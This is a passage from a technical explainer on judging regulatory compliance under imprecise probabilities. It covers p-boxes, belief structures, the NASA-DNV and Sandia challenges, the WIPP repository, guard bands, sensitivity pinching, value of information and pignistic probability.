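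The groups' final results varied widely. Some groups used as few as 100 simulated cases for each setting of the unknown constants, and others used as many as 10,000. With too few cases, a group could miss a cluster of bad outcomes and report too narrow a range. Crespo therefore advises analysts to repeat the calculation with more cases until the result stops changing. He also argues that decision makers should accept an inconclusive result when the evidence supports only a wide range, and that the analyst "does not need to apologize" for it. In the two-barrier example, the analyst would report the verdict as undetermined.

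NASA's next challenge, in 2019, added a requirement that groups design for reliability as well as assess it. At least two responses combined the rival approaches. *Robust optimization of a dynamic Black box system* (Lye, 2021) used Bayesian updating to learn about the inputs from data, then probability bounds analysis to estimate the failure probability. Miralles-Dolz and Rocchetta also combined the two. An analyst can therefore use Bayes' rule where there are data and keep the remaining uncertainty as bounds.

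### The 2025 challenge

In 2025, NASA and the Norwegian risk-management company DNV ran a challenge that finally included a limit. Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025), in *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty*, asked for the best-performing design whose failure probability stays at or below 0.001, and then 0.0001. This had to hold for every value of the unknown constants that the evidence allowed, which means comparing the upper bound on the failure probability with the limit.

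DNV (2024) kept the nature of the physical system secret so that no group could use specialist knowledge of it. Each group received a simulation program and 100 observations of a starting design. NASA and DNV also let each group choose ten designs and get 100 observations of each. The program had two randomly varying inputs, three unknown constants and three design settings, and produced six responses over time. The system failed if response 4 exceeded 2,750, response 5 exceeded 2,000 or response 6 exceeded 1,000.

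Rocchetta, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization for solving the 2025 NASA-DNV Challenge*, built three models of the uncertainty. The first is a Dempster-Shafer structure of nested sets, the second matches simulations to the nearest observations, and the third uses beta distributions with interval parameters, which form a p-box. Könecke, Schneider and Hanss (2025), in *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty*, used possibility theory, a related method that derives its bounds from nested sets. For the starting design, each method gives a level that a response should exceed with a probability of at most 0.001:

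| Method | Response 4 (fails above 2,750) | Response 5 (fails above 2,000) | Response 6 (fails above 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested Dempster-Shafer sets | 739 | 533 | 284 |
| Nearest observations | 1,056 | 519 | 441 |
| Beta distributions with interval parameters | 1,660 | 1,084 | 542 |
| Possibility theory | 3,712 | 1,755 | 1,591 |

Every response stays within its threshold with the required probability under the first three methods, but responses 4 and 6 may not under possibility theory. Even at the weaker level of 0.05, the figure for response 6 is 1,036, above its threshold. Each of the two groups chose its own additional observations, so their data only partly overlapped. However, a single group produced the results for the first three methods, and these still differ by a factor of more than two for response 4.

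The observations can't show which method is right. The starting design didn't fail in any of its 100 observations, from which Rocchetta and colleagues calculated an upper confidence bound of 3.6% on its failure probability, 36 times the limit of 0.001. Any claim about failure probabilities as small as 0.001 or 0.0001 therefore depends on the simulation program and on how each group described the inputs. The groups also estimated the unknown constants differently. For one constant, the best-fitting value was 0.60 in Rocchetta and colleagues' analysis and 0.45 in Könecke and colleagues'.

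Some evidence suggests that the narrower bounds were too narrow. Rocchetta and colleagues report that the average performance observed for some designs fell outside the bounds from their nearest-observation model. Könecke and colleagues expected their method to be among the more cautious, but fully evaluating one candidate design with it would have taken more than 100 days of processor time. They therefore searched for the best design with a fast approximation, so any argument that the design complies must also account for the approximation's error.

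## Comparing the bound with the limit

The NASA and DNV challenge accepted a design only if the upper bound on its failure probability was at or below the limit. In general, comparing bounds with a limit can give any of three verdicts:

- **Compliance:** the upper bound is at or below the limit.
- **Violation:** the lower bound is above the limit.
- **Undetermined:** the limit lies inside the bounds, so the evidence shows neither.

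In the two-barrier example, the probability of harm is between 0.0001 and 0.002 and the limit is 0.001, so the verdict is undetermined. The limit lies near the middle of the range, but this doesn't mean the system has a 50% chance of complying.

The verdict also depends on how the analyst calculated the bounds. Rigorous bounds that are wider than necessary can make a clear verdict undetermined, but they can't produce a false finding of compliance or violation. For example, if the limit were 0.089, the loose upper bound of 0.0899 on the probability that at least one barrier fails would leave the verdict undetermined, although the exact bound of 0.088 meets the limit. Sampled bounds can be too narrow, so even a thousand combinations below the limit don't prove compliance, although one clearly above it is enough to rule out a finding of compliance.

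### Limits on a percentile, a mean or a whole curve

Many rules limit something other than a single probability. The repair times of barrier 1, which have a maximum of 10 hours and a mean of 2, can give all three verdicts:

| Requirement | Share of repairs finished in time | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all repairs within 4 hours | 50% to 100% | compliance |
| 90% of repairs within 8 hours | 75% to 100% | undetermined |
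| 90% of repairs within 1 hour | 0% to 89% | violation |

These limits are on percentiles, so an analyst can also read the p-box horizontally, at a cumulative probability of 0.9, to get bounds on the 90th percentile. It lies between 1.1 and 10 hours, which leads to the same verdicts.

An analyst checks a limit on the mean against bounds on the mean. In a Dempster-Shafer structure, the lower bound is the mass-weighted average of the focal elements' lower ends, and the upper bound is the same average of their upper ends. The ten repair records put the mean between 0.3 and 3.7 hours, so it meets a limit of 4 hours even though one repair may have taken 10 hours. An analyst who kept only the two curves of the p-box built from the range and mean could not tell whether the mean meets a limit of 3 hours, even though the staff know that it is 2 hours.

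Whether a company meets a limit can depend on whether the limit applies to each case or to the average. In the earlier example of a company with many plants, at least three quarters of the plants meet the limit of 0.001, assuming that the quality of one barrier is unrelated to that of the other. The average probability of harm over all plants lies between 0.000225 and 0.00105. The company therefore satisfies a rule that 70% of plants must comply, but it may not satisfy a rule that the average must comply, because the upper bound on the average is slightly above the limit.

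A regulator may also limit a whole exceedance curve. The system complies if the upper exceedance curve, 1 − L(x), is at or below the limit at every x, and violates the rule if the lower curve, 1 − U(x), is above it at any x. However, checking each point separately can miss a violation. Suppose at most half of all demands for repair may cause any downtime, and at most 10% may cause more than 2 hours. The p-box allows each share to be within its limit, so neither check finds a violation. But if both limits were met, the mean downtime could be at most 1.8 hours, with 40% of demands causing 2 hours and 10% causing 10. Since the true mean is 2 hours, the barrier must break at least one of the limits.

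Evidence theory allows a finer answer than the three verdicts, because the analyst can calculate the belief and plausibility of compliance. If the limit applies to a whole curve, each focal element produces a bundle of exceedance curves. The element's mass counts towards belief only if every curve in the bundle complies, and towards plausibility if at least one does. If a rule requires 90% assurance of compliance, a belief of at least 0.9 satisfies it, a plausibility below 0.9 fails it, and any other result is again undetermined.

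### A waste repository judged by its average

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds radioactive waste from US defence work, mostly contaminated items such as clothing, tools and soil. The Department of Energy (DOE) buries the waste about 655 metres down, in a salt layer that will slowly close around it. Every five years, DOE must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the site still complies with the rules, and EPA decides whether it does (*Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, EPA, 2022).

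The limits cover the 10,000 years after disposal and constrain two points on an exceedance curve. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Containment requirements*, the chance that total releases exceed certain permitted quantities must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance that they exceed ten times those quantities must be less than 1 in 1,000. Because nobody can observe a repository for 10,000 years, the regulation requires only a "reasonable expectation" of compliance.

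EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006) requires DOE to calculate the risk by giving each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, drawing random sets of values and computing one exceedance curve per set. DOE must compute enough curves for the highest to exceed the 99th percentile of all possible curves with a probability of at least 0.95. About 300 are enough, since the chance that all 300 fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99 to the power 300, or 0.049. DOE must display every curve, but compliance depends only on their mean, which must meet both limits with 95% statistical confidence.

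In DOE's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2009), the mean curve meets the limits easily. It gives a 1 in 10 chance of releasing more than 0.10 times the permitted quantities, against a limit of 1. It gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing more than 0.72 times, against a limit of 10. The upper confidence limits for these two values are 0.11 and 0.92. All 300 individual curves also stay within the limits, so judging by the mean didn't affect the verdict.

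In a closer case, the mean could meet the limit even though some of the parameter values that DOE considered possible would exceed it. Suppose one curve in 200 gave a probability of 0.1 for the larger release and the others gave zero. The mean would be 0.0005, half the limit, but that one curve would exceed the limit a hundredfold. The 95% confidence requirement doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the error from calculating a finite number of curves. More computer runs reduce that error even if the parameters are poorly known. With uniform distributions for the two barriers, the mean probability of harm is 0.00075. Enough runs would show with any desired confidence that this mean meets the limit, even though the true probability could be 0.002.

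A companion rule in FindLaw's *Results of compliance assessments* requires both the mean and the median radiation dose to meet the limit with 95% confidence. Adding the median rarely helps, because a few very high doses raise the mean but barely change the median, which usually makes the mean the stricter test.

EPA's checks give more protection. In its 1998 review, EPA found inconsistencies in some parameter values and distributions and required DOE to repeat the calculation. In the 2004 application, DOE had used the wrong sampling files, so some sets of inputs appeared more than once. It had also run one release model 50 times instead of 300, which may have made the range of releases too narrow. EPA again required a new calculation. EPA (2025) approved two replacement waste panels although it had concerns about several of DOE's inputs. When it adjusted those inputs in its own analysis,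 the mean releases still stayed below the limits. EPA expects the next five-yearly application by 26 November 2026.

### The 2014 tank challenge

Sandia's 2014 challenge included a safety limit, which its 2002 problems lacked. *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge* set out the problem. It supplied data, a computer model and a safety requirement, and asked participants to support a decision with evidence about the quality of the model's predictions. A fictional company owns 450 pressurised storage tanks, one of which failed a routine safety test but did not break. The company wants to know whether the others can stay in service for a few years while it orders replacements. The safety requirement is that the highest stress in a tank's wall must have a probability below 0.001 of exceeding the yield stress, at which the steel starts to deform permanently.

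Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016) used p-boxes in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*. They described the height and composition of the liquid with intervals, and the gas pressure with a precise distribution. They used normal distributions for the wall thickness, radius and stiffness, with means known only within intervals. They made 50 outer draws, each with 200 inner draws, to get a p-box for the highest stress.

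They then widened this p-box to account for two kinds of error in the model. The calculated stress fell whenever they divided the tank wall into a finer mesh, so they extended the p-box downwards by 24%. To account for the model's simplifications, they compared its predictions with ten stress values inferred from measured movements of the wall, because nobody had measured the stress itself. Based on this comparison, they extended the p-box by a further 1,878 psi downwards and 4,067 psi upwards (the yield stress is about 44,000 psi). The only measurements of yield stress came from ten places on the tank that had failed the test.

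The result was a failure probability between 0 and 0.0034. The limit of 0.001 lies inside these bounds, so the outcome is undetermined under the three-verdict rule. Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tanks are "not safe". They acknowledge that the tanks may be safe, but argue that a decision maker will want to know why the range is so wide. Their conclusion makes sense as a recommendation to a company that must show its tanks are safe, but it overstates the evidence, since the lower bound is zero.

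The upper bound of 0.0034 also depends on an assumption about how stress and strength are related. Choudhary and colleagues read it from the point where the highest stress curve crosses the lowest strength curve, which gives the failure probability only if the most heavily stressed tanks are always the weakest. If stress and strength are independent, a direct calculation from the same two curves gives an upper bound of about 0.0002, which would meet the requirement. With no assumption about dependence, the upper bound is about 0.006. Corrosion could plausibly link stress and strength by thinning the wall and weakening the steel at the same time, but the problem statement gave no information about this. The verdict therefore depends on whether corrosion links the two, but the reported bounds don't show this.

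### Guard bands

Laboratories have the same difficulty when a measurement falls close to a specification limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, addresses it with guard bands. A guard band is the margin between the limit and the highest reading an inspector will accept.

Suppose a relief valve must open at no more than 10 bar, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of its error) of 0.1 bar. The guard band is commonly set at twice the standard uncertainty, so the inspector accepts the valve only if the reading is at most 9.8 bar. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a valve that reads exactly 9.8 has about a 2% chance of opening above 10. An inspector who wants equally strong grounds for rejecting a valve needs a reading above 10.2. A reading between 9.8 and 10.2 supports neither decision. The guide also describes simple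 acceptance, where the inspector uses no guard band and accepts any reading up to 10. The risk of a wrong decision close to the limit is then nearly 50%, and the maker and the user of the valve share it.

Applied to the two barriers, the three practices lead to three different outcomes:

| Practice | Comparison | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over uniform distributions, as for the waste repository | 0.00075 against 0.001 | limit met |
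| Upper bound alone, as for the tanks | 0.002 against 0.001 | "not safe" |
| Guard band of twice the standard uncertainty | 0.00075 against 0.0002 for acceptance and 0.0018 for rejection | neither accepted nor rejected |

The guard band in this table relies on the same uniform distributions as the mean, because intervals alone can't give a standard uncertainty of 0.0004. An analyst who has bounds doesn't need a guard band for what is unknown about the barriers, since the upper bound already allows for it, but does need one for simulation noise. If each sampled failure probability comes from 100,000 simulated demands, its standard error near 0.001 is about 0.0001. The sampled upper bound should then be no higher than 0.0008 before anyone claims compliance, even if the search has found the worst combination of inputs.

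### What an undetermined verdict permits

More evidence can settle an undetermined verdict. If tests lowered the upper bound for barrier 1 from 0.04 to 0.02, the upper bound on harm would fall to 0.001 and the system would comply. Choosing which input to test requires a separate analysis. Sometimes a more accurate calculation is enough. In the tank problem, a finer mesh would probably have lowered the highest calculated stress, but each run would have taken 1,100 processor hours instead of 105.

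Engineers can also change the system. Adding a third barrier that fails independently of the other two, and on no more than half of all demands, would halve the upper bound on harm to 0.001 without any new information about barriers 1 and 2. Restricting how people use the system can also reduce the upper bound. Choudhary and colleagues found that the highest stress in the tanks depended most on the liquid level, so the company could fill them less while it waited for better data or new tanks.

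If neither is possible in time, the same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on which side bears the burden of proof and so loses when the evidence is insufficient. If the operator must prove that the two-barrier system is safe, it stays shut until the upper bound falls to 0.001. If the regulator must prove that it is dangerous, it keeps running until the lower bound rises above 0.001. In EPA guidance, the confidence interval is the primary tool for testing groundwater against a standard, and the burden of proof determines which end of the interval matters. Proving pollution requires the lower end to be above the standard, while proving that a clean-up worked requires the upper end to be below it.

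Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the harm from each kind of mistake and on who can gather the evidence, so the calculation can't determine it. There is a good case for putting the burden on the operator of a new chemical plant, who profits from the plant and controls access to it. But if a hospital's emergency generator is already in use, switching it off may be more dangerous than the fault under investigation.

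The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, is a separate choice. DOE bears the burden of proof for the waste repository, but the standard is a reasonable expectation, since no repository could open if the regulation required certainty.

### Two objections

Critics can object that an opponent could block any approval by proposing a wide enough bound, for example by claiming that barrier 2 in the two-barrier system might fail every time. The usual answer is that a wide bound needs support just as a narrow one does. If barrier 2's maintenance records rule out such a high failure rate, the claim fails. If they don't, the opponent has found a real gap in the evidence. A regulator can also test whether a doubt matters before arguing about who is right, as EPA did in 2025 when it put its own values into DOE's calculation.

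This answer works less well for long chains of uncertain inputs. Suppose the risk is the product of six factors, each known to within a factor of two in either direction. The upper bound is then 64 times the best estimate, because the calculation allows all six factors to be at their worst together. The analyst can report compliance only if the best estimate is at most 1/64 of the limit. If the errors in the six factors are unrelated, they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once, and a regulator who insists on the upper bound will reject many safe systems. The analyst can reduce the problem by using masses or distributions wherever evidence supports them, but where the evidence consists only of intervals, the method cannot treat the worst combination as unlikely. In such cases the regulator should at least see how many inputs must be at their worst for the system to exceed the limit.

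An undetermined verdict is useful even though a regulator must say yes or no. The verdict describes the evidence, and the regulator uses the burden of proof to turn it into a decision. The operator of the two-barrier system would be refused permission whether the verdict was that the system breaks the limit or that the evidence doesn't settle it. But the engineers would need to revisit the design in the first case, while tests might be enough in the second.

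Regulators can also grant conditional approval. EPA certified the waste repository in 1998 subject to four conditions, including requirements for how DOE closes filled panels and checks the waste. EPA inspects the site, reviews every significant change, and can modify, suspend or revoke the certification. Conditional approval suits an undetermined verdict if the harm would develop slowly enough for the regulator to step in, but it is much less suitable if the first failure could be catastrophic. Some decisions require a single probability, for instance to compare the cost of an extra barrier with the harm it would prevent.

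### How verdicts go wrong

A correct calculation can lead to a wrong verdict if the bound and the limit measure different quantities. The two-barrier limit is 0.001 per demand. If the limit were 0.001 per year and the system received five demands a year, the expected number of harmful events would be between 0.0005 and 0.01 a year. Comparing the per-demand bound with that yearly limit would understate the risk by a factor of five.

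Splitting a risk into parts can make it look acceptable when the total could exceed the limit. Two separate hazards with upper bounds of 0.0008 each fall below a limit of 0.001 when an analyst checks them one at a time, but their combined probability could be as high as 0.0016. If the limit applies to the whole plant, the analyst has to add the upper bounds and compare the sum with the limit.

A verdict also applies only to the risks that its limit covers. In 2014 two accidents at the waste repository, one of which released radioactive material underground, stopped DOE from placing more waste there for nearly three years. The containment limits concern releases after disposal, so even correct long-term calculations would not cover the risk of an accident during operation.

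The hardest error to detect is narrowing the bounds after the limit is known. Suppose the first calculation for the two barriers gives an upper bound of 0.002. The analyst then reexamines the inputs and finds an argument that barrier 1 never fails more than 2% of the time, which lowers the bound to exactly 0.001. The argument may be sound, but the analyst looked for it only because the first answer was unwelcome, and nobody looked equally hard for reasons to raise the bound. The analyst could also narrow the bounds by choosing a different combination rule, as with sources A and B for barrier 2.

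Opponents also do the opposite, widening the inputs until the upper bound exceeds the limit. To guard against both, analysts can commit in writing to the inputs and the rules for combining them before anyone calculates the result. If new evidence justifies a change, they can report the verdicts with and without it, and have a reviewer who hasn't seen either result check the reasons for the change.

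## Finding which uncertainty to reduce

When a verdict is undetermined, better information about one input may settle it, but the analyst has to choose which input to study before seeing any results. Pinching is one way to compare the candidates. The analyst replaces one uncertain input with a more precise one, repeats the calculation and checks how much the result narrows. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, express the narrowing as a percentage:

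narrowing = 100 × (1 − new width / old width).

The replacement is hypothetical. Nobody knows yet what a study would find, so the analyst assumes a result and works out its consequences.

### Pinching the two barriers

If the barriers fail independently, the probability of harm lies between 0.0001 and 0.002, a width of 0.0019. Suppose barrier 1's failure probability were exactly 0.025, the midpoint of its interval. The probability of harm would then lie between 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.00025 and 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125. The new width is 0.001, so the narrowing is 47%. Here are the results for the midpoints and both ends of each interval:

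| Supposed value | Probability of harm | Narrowing | Limit of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier 1 at 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 79% | met |
| Barrier 1 at 0.025 | 0.00025 to 0.00125 | 47% | undetermined |
| Barrier 1 at 0.04 | 0.0004 to 0.002 | 16% | undetermined |
| Barrier 2 at 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.0004 | 84% | met |
| Barrier 2 at 0.03 | 0.0003 to 0.0012 | 53% | undetermined |
| Barrier 2 at 0.05 | 0.0005 to 0.002 | 21% | undetermined |

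Barrier 2 looks slightly more worth studying when the barriers are pinched at their midpoints, but the figures depend heavily on the values chosen, because the fixed probability multiplies the width of the other interval. Someone wanting to sell tests of barrier 1 could pinch it at 0.01 and barrier 2 at 0.05, and report 79% for barrier 1 against 21% for barrier 2. Ferson and Tucker list such gaming among the method's pitfalls. The best protection is to report the whole range for each input, here 16 to 79% for barrier 1 and 21 to 84% for barrier 2. These ranges overlap so much that they give little reason to prefer either barrier.

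The percentages are also not shares of a total, since even their low ends add up to 163%. Ferson and Tucker give a simpler case, the product of three numbers that each lie between 0 and 2. The product lies between 0 and 8, and fixing any one of the numbers at 1 halves that range, so each number has a narrowing of 50%, as it would in a product of twenty such numbers.

A pinched result always lies inside the original bounds, because those bounds already allowed for the supposed value. The analyst can use this fact to check the software without extra calculations. If a pinched result extends beyond the original bounds, at least one of the two calculations is wrong.

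### Removing chance or lack of knowledge

An input can be more than an interval, and the analyst then has to decide which part of its uncertainty to remove. Ferson and Tucker describe four kinds of replacement:

- **A precise distribution** removes the lack of knowledge and leaves the chance variation. This is the right replacement for planning a study, since a study can reveal how repair times vary but can't stop them varying.
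- **A single value** removes both. For a quantity that really varies, such as repair time, only an engineering change could achieve this, for example a rule that the crew swaps the whole unit in exactly two hours.
- **A fixed but unknown value** removes the chance variation and leaves the lack of knowledge. It answers the question of what would follow if a quantity that seemed to vary turned out to be constant. The ten repair records for barrier 1 allow this only for a constant between 1 and 2 hours, the one range that all three focal elements share.
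- **A narrower interval or p-box** removes part of the uncertainty, which is what most real studies do.

Analysts can pinch dependence too. When nothing is known about how the two barriers' failures are related, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of harm between 0 and 0.04. Assuming independence narrows this interval by 95%, to a width of 0.0019. An exact value for either barrier could not narrow it nearly as much while the dependence remains unknown. To justify assuming independence, engineers would have to look for common causes of failure, such as location, manufacture, vibration, humidity and fire, which Ferson and colleagues list.

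### Three measures of width

For an interval, the width is simply the upper end minus the lower end. A p-box offers more choices.

The range depends only on the lowest and highest possible values, so a quantity that is almost always near the middle can have the same range as one that is often at the extremes.

Ferson and Tucker mostly measure uncertainty by the area between the two curves of the p-box. For a Dempster-Shafer structure made of intervals, this area equals the average width of the focal elements, weighted by mass. The area is zero for any precise distribution, however spread out, so it measures only lack of knowledge.

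The third measure is the gap between the curves at the limit, which is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of exceeding it. This is usually the most relevant measure for a compliance question, and it can give a very different result from the area. In the company with many plants, at least 75% of plants meet the limit of 0.001, and possibly all do. Suppose a survey finds that barrier 2 fails with a probability of 0.015 in the better half of the plants and 0.035 in the other half. The area falls by 55%, but the gap at the limit does not change, because the probability of harm in plants where both barriers are of the poorer kind still lies between 0.0007 and 0.0014. The share of plants certain to comply therefore stays at 75%.

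Variance is a common measure of uncertainty for precise distributions, but a p-box contains many distributions, so its variance is usually an interval. Ferson and Tucker conclude that no single measure is best for every purpose.

### Narrowing and the verdict

The assumption that narrows the bounds on harm the most does not always change the verdict. Assuming independence narrows the bounds by 95% but leaves the verdict undetermined. Assuming perfect dependence narrows them by only 25%, to between 0.01 and 0.04, but changes the verdict to a violation.

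Two reductions in uncertainty can also narrow the bounds equally but lead to different verdicts. Fixing barrier 2's failure probability at 0.03 leaves bounds 0.0009 wide and doesn't settle whether the system complies. Showing that barrier 1 fails at most 2% of the time leaves bounds of 0.0001 to 0.001, which are equally wide, but the system complies.

Working backwards from the limit is therefore more useful for judging compliance. If the barriers fail independently and barrier 1's failure probability might be as high as 0.04, the system is certain to comply only if barrier 2's is at or below 0.001 / 0.04 = 0.025. If barrier 2's might be as high as 0.05, barrier 1's has to be at or below 0.02. Studying one barrier alone cannot show a violation, since its failure probability would have to be above 0.1, which is outside both intervals. Exact values for both barriers would always show whether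 the system complies.

No such thresholds exist if the dependence between the barriers is unknown. The upper bound on harm is then the smaller of the two barriers' highest failure probabilities, and neither barrier's failure probability can be as low as 0.001. Neither testing one barrier nor proving independence can settle the verdict alone, but doing both might. Pinching one input at a time would miss this, so the most important inputs are worth pinching in pairs as well.

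### The dike

Ferson and Tucker tried the method on a version of the coastal dike problem. They calculated the dike's safety margin, its strength minus the stress from the waves. The bounds put the probability of failure between 0 and 0.044. They then pinched each of the six inputs, first to a central value or distribution and then to others that the evidence allowed, and measured the narrowing of the safety margin by area:

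| Input | Narrowing, central choice | Narrowing, all choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor for the model's error | 53% | 41 to 60% |
| Wave height | 23% | 15 to 30% |
| Block thickness | 10% | 9.2 to 11% |
| Slope of the dike's face | 6.5% | 3.8 to 9.1% |
| Block density | 5.5% | 4.7 to 5.7% |
| Wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0 to 5.2% |

The first three inputs keep the same order whatever the choice, and Ferson and Tucker are quite confident in that order. The last three overlap. The top-ranked input, the model-error factor, is awkward because the analysts added it to express their own doubts about the formula, and no study may be able to determine it precisely.

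The range of 41 to 60% also doesn't show how much the result for this factor depends on the value assumed. The factor lies between 3.0 and 5.2, and low values are bad for the dike. In a direct calculation from the same inputs, setting the factor to its midpoint of 4.1 lowers the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.044 to below 0.001, but setting it to 3.0 leaves the bound at 0.044. Learning the factor's value could therefore remove nearly all the doubt about failure or none of it, although the narrowing by area is large in both cases.

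A low rank doesn't justify leaving an input out, because several low-ranked inputs may matter a great deal together. If the model is too complicated, Ferson and Tucker recommend replacing a detailed p-box with its full range, which can't understate the uncertainty.

### Variance-based indices

When every input has a precise probability distribution, analysts routinely use Sobol' indices to rank the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's value:

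S = variance of E(result | input) / variance of the result.

Here E(result | input) is the expected result once the input's value is known. Further indices measure the share of variance due to interactions between inputs. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) shows that all the indices add up to 1 if the inputs are independent. With uniform distributions on the two barrier intervals, barrier 1 accounts for 42% of the variance, barrier 2 for 52% and their interaction for 6%.

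These figures are true shares, and they don't depend on assuming a single value, because the index averages over all the values in the intervals. But averaging requires a distribution, which the intervals don't provide. The choice of distribution matters little in this example. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithms of the values gives 39%, 52% and 8%, so barrier 2 still comes first.

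A more serious problem arises when inputs also vary by chance. Ferson and Tucker add two quantities, A and B. A is uniform, with a minimum between 4 and 5 and a maximum between 5 and 6. B is normal, with a variance of 1 and a mean between 8 and 9. At the central estimates, B accounts for 92% of the variance of the sum, but replacing either input with its central distribution narrows the p-box of the sum by 47%. An analyst who ranked the inputs by variance would overrate the value of studying B, because most of B's variance is chance, which no study can remove.

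*Uncertainty-based sensitivity indices for imprecise probability distributions* (Hall, 2006) extends the variance-based index to sets of distributions, so each input has a lower and an upper index. If the analyst knows only an interval for each of the two barriers, either barrier's index could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Barrier 1 accounts for none of the variance if its distribution is concentrated at one value and barrier 2's is spread out, and the reverse is also possible. The indices become informative only when the analyst knows more about the distributions.

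Schöbi and Sudret assume that the analyst knows each distribution's type and has intervals for its parameters. They find the lowest and highest index for each input over all allowed parameter values. To limit the computation, they fit a polynomial approximation to one set of model runs and reuse it for every parameter value. Because they hold the parameters fixed while calculating each index, the variance comes entirely from chance. A high index therefore identifies an input whose variation engineers might want to control, but not necessarily one they should study further.

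### What a study costs and what it might find

The strongest objection to pinching is that it ignores both the cost of a study and the likelihood of a useful result. Value-of-information analysis accounts for both by comparing the expected benefit of deciding after the study with the expected benefit of deciding now. The study is worth doing if the difference exceeds its cost.

Suppose the operator of the two-barrier system may run it only after showing compliance, and permission is worth $1 million. An exact measurement would cost $100,000 for barrier 1 and $200,000 for barrier 2. With uniform distributions, there is a 33% chance that barrier 1 is at or below 0.02 and a 37.5% chance that barrier 2 is at or below 0.025. Measuring barrier 1 is therefore worth about $233,000 after subtracting its cost, and measuring barrier 2 about $175,000. Pinching at the midpoints favoured barrier 2, but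 the operator should measure barrier 1 because that measurement costs less.

The analyst has again assumed the uniform distributions without evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proposes calculating the value of research for every distribution that the evidence allows, and Hall likewise derives a lower and an upper value. With only the intervals, the chance that barrier 1 is good enough could be anything from 0 to 1, so the net value of testing it could be anything from a loss of $100,000 to a gain of $900,000. If the bounds on the inputs assume no more than the evidence supports, the value of a study can therefore be as undetermined as the verdict.

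The operator may still be able to decide, because the calculation needs only a bound on that chance. Testing barrier 1 is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that it fails at most 2% of the time, and testing barrier 2 is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that it fails at most 2.5% of the time. Engineers who know the valves may be willing to say that the chance is above 10%, even if they would refuse to specify a full distribution.

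Both chances hold only if the study gives an exact value. If barrier 2's true value is 0.024, an exact measurement would show compliance, but a test programme that only narrows it to between 0.02 and 0.028 would leave the upper bound on harm at 0.00112, still above the limit. Before paying for a study, the analyst should pinch the input to an interval as wide as the one the study is likely to produce.

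## Reducing a belief structure to one probability

Suppose the two-barrier system is already running, and its operator can add a third barrier that fails on half of all demands, independently of the other two. If each harmful event costs $1 million, the third barrier saves an average of $500,000 times the current probability of harm. That probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.002, so the saving is between $50 and $1,000 per demand. The operator should buy the barrier if it costs $30 per demand and turn it down if it costs $1,200. If it costs $450, the bounds don't show whether it is worth buying, but the operator still has to decide.

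*The intersection probability* (2022) points out that many situations, like this one, call for a single decision. Some rules use only one bound. A decision-maker using a maximin rule assumes the worst case, where the barrier saves $1,000, and buys it. One using a maximax rule assumes the best case, where the barrier saves $50, and doesn't buy it. A decision-maker could also pick the most spread-out distribution that fits the bounds, but this can require difficult optimisation. A simpler approach is to divide the masses of a Dempster-Shafer structure according to a fixed formula, which gives one probability distribution and so one expected cost for each option.

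### Believing and betting

*The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) distinguishes a credal level, where people hold beliefs in the form of belief functions, from a pignistic level, where they use probabilities to make decisions. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) accepts the standard argument that anyone who decides without a probability function can be shown to act irrationally. But he says this argument applies only to decisions, so the evidence can stay in its original form until somebody has to decide.

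The conversion shares each focal element's mass equally among its members:

BetP(x) = [sum of m(A)/|A| over all focal elements A that contain x] / (1 − m(∅))

|A| is the number of members of A, and BetP(x) is the pignistic probability of x. The mass on the empty set, m(∅), is zero in ordinary Dempster-Shafer structures, but Smets allows it to be positive, for instance when sources conflict.

Suppose an engineer investigating a shutdown gives a mass of 0.5 to "pump", 0.2 to "pump or valve" and 0.3 to "pump, valve or sensor":

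| Cause | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.2/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.7 |
| Valve | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.2 |
| Sensor | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3/3 = 0.1 |

The pignistic probability always lies between belief and plausibility. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2008) note that its formula is equivalent to the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members.

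Smets (2005) extended the model for belief functions on real numbers to masses on intervals. Each interval's mass is spread evenly over its length, so the pignistic density at x is the sum of m(A)/width(A) over all focal intervals A that contain x. For the ten repair records of barrier 1, the masses were 0.6 on 0 to 2 hours, 0.3 on 1 to 5 hours and 0.1 on 0 to 10 hours. A quarter of the second interval and six tenths of the third lie above 4 hours, so the pignistic probability that a repair takes longer than 4 hours is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.135. The belief and plausibility of the same event were 0 and 0.4.

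Probability mass cannot be spread evenly over an interval with no upper end. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band for 15 measurements left a mass of 0.338 with no upper limit, so an analyst who wants a pignistic probability from it first has to choose a maximum. Doubling a large maximum roughly doubles the resulting mean.

### The argument from linearity

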